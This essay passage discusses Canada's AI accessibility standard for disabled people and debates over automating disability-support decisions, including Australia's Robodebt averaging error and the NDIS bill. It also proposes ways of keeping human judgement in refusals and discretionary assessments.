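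According to Accessibility Standards Canada's *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025), the standard aims to give disabled people equitable benefits from AI, protect them from unfair harm, and give them choices, "including the choice not to use AI". The value of that choice depends on the alternative. If software answers a claim in a day and a human assessor takes three months, someone who needs the money will choose the software.

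The standard focuses on processes and intended outcomes. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre, precise technical rules would not cover the diversity of disabled people's requirements or keep up with changes in AI, though more precise guidance will support the standard. This approach is sensible because the problem differs from one setting to the next, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether an organisation has complied than if the standard set, for example, a maximum error rate.

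Compliance is also voluntary. *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says that the standard sets broad requirements for organisations that develop, buy or use AI, but that no authority in Canada can legally enforce it. The agency can recommend its standards to the responsible minister, and a government department or a bank could write this one into its contracts with suppliers. Until something like that happens, the standard will probably have most influence on organisations that already want to improve.

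### Decisions that should not be automated

Some critics think better design is the wrong response, at least for decisions about disability support. In *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, Van Toorn argues that automating support planning in the NDIS means knowingly accepting predictable harms for the sake of efficiency. She notes that an earlier Australian government attempted similar reforms in 2021 and abandoned them as too risky and politically untenable.

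Robodebt was an automated scheme that demanded money back from Australian welfare recipients. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly reported no income. The annual figure and the arithmetic could both be correct, but averaging discarded when the income was earned, which determined whether the person owed anything. The government later accepted that debts based on averaging were unlawful.

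The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney takes a less sweeping position. In a submission on the 2026 NDIS bill, it accepted that errors are inevitable in such complex decisions but objected that the bill weakened protections for human discretion, responsibility and review. 3CR's *Automated decision-making affecting people's lives in the new NDIS Bill* (2026), which introduces a radio interview with the institute's Sarah Sacher, distinguishes decisions that may be suitable for automation from those that require human discretion and judgement.

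Under that test, software could add up travel receipts or renew the award of someone whose circumstances had not changed. It should not decide whether an adjustment is reasonable, because that means weighing costs and a disabled person's account of a setting that may never have existed. Many decisions involve both kinds of work, so an agency would have to separate them. For example, software could calculate the cost of ten hours' support while a person decides whether the claimant needs ten.

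A yes-or-no benefit allows another compromise, in which software can approve a claim but never refuse one. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, it approves 600 straightforward ones and sends the other 400 to assessors. A mistaken approval costs the agency money, but no claimant loses support unless a person has considered the case. However, people in unusual circumstances would be over-represented among the 400 and would wait longer. The agency would need to use some of the staff time it saved to reach them sooner.

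Accurate classification does not always make automation appropriate. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of Britain's use of algorithms during the COVID-19 pandemic to add people to the list of those advised to stay at home. This offered people at high risk better protection from the virus, but it also put them at risk of isolation and made it harder for them to take part in the workplace. Someone could belong on the list on medical grounds and still have good reasons for wanting to go to work, which could not be factored into a risk score.
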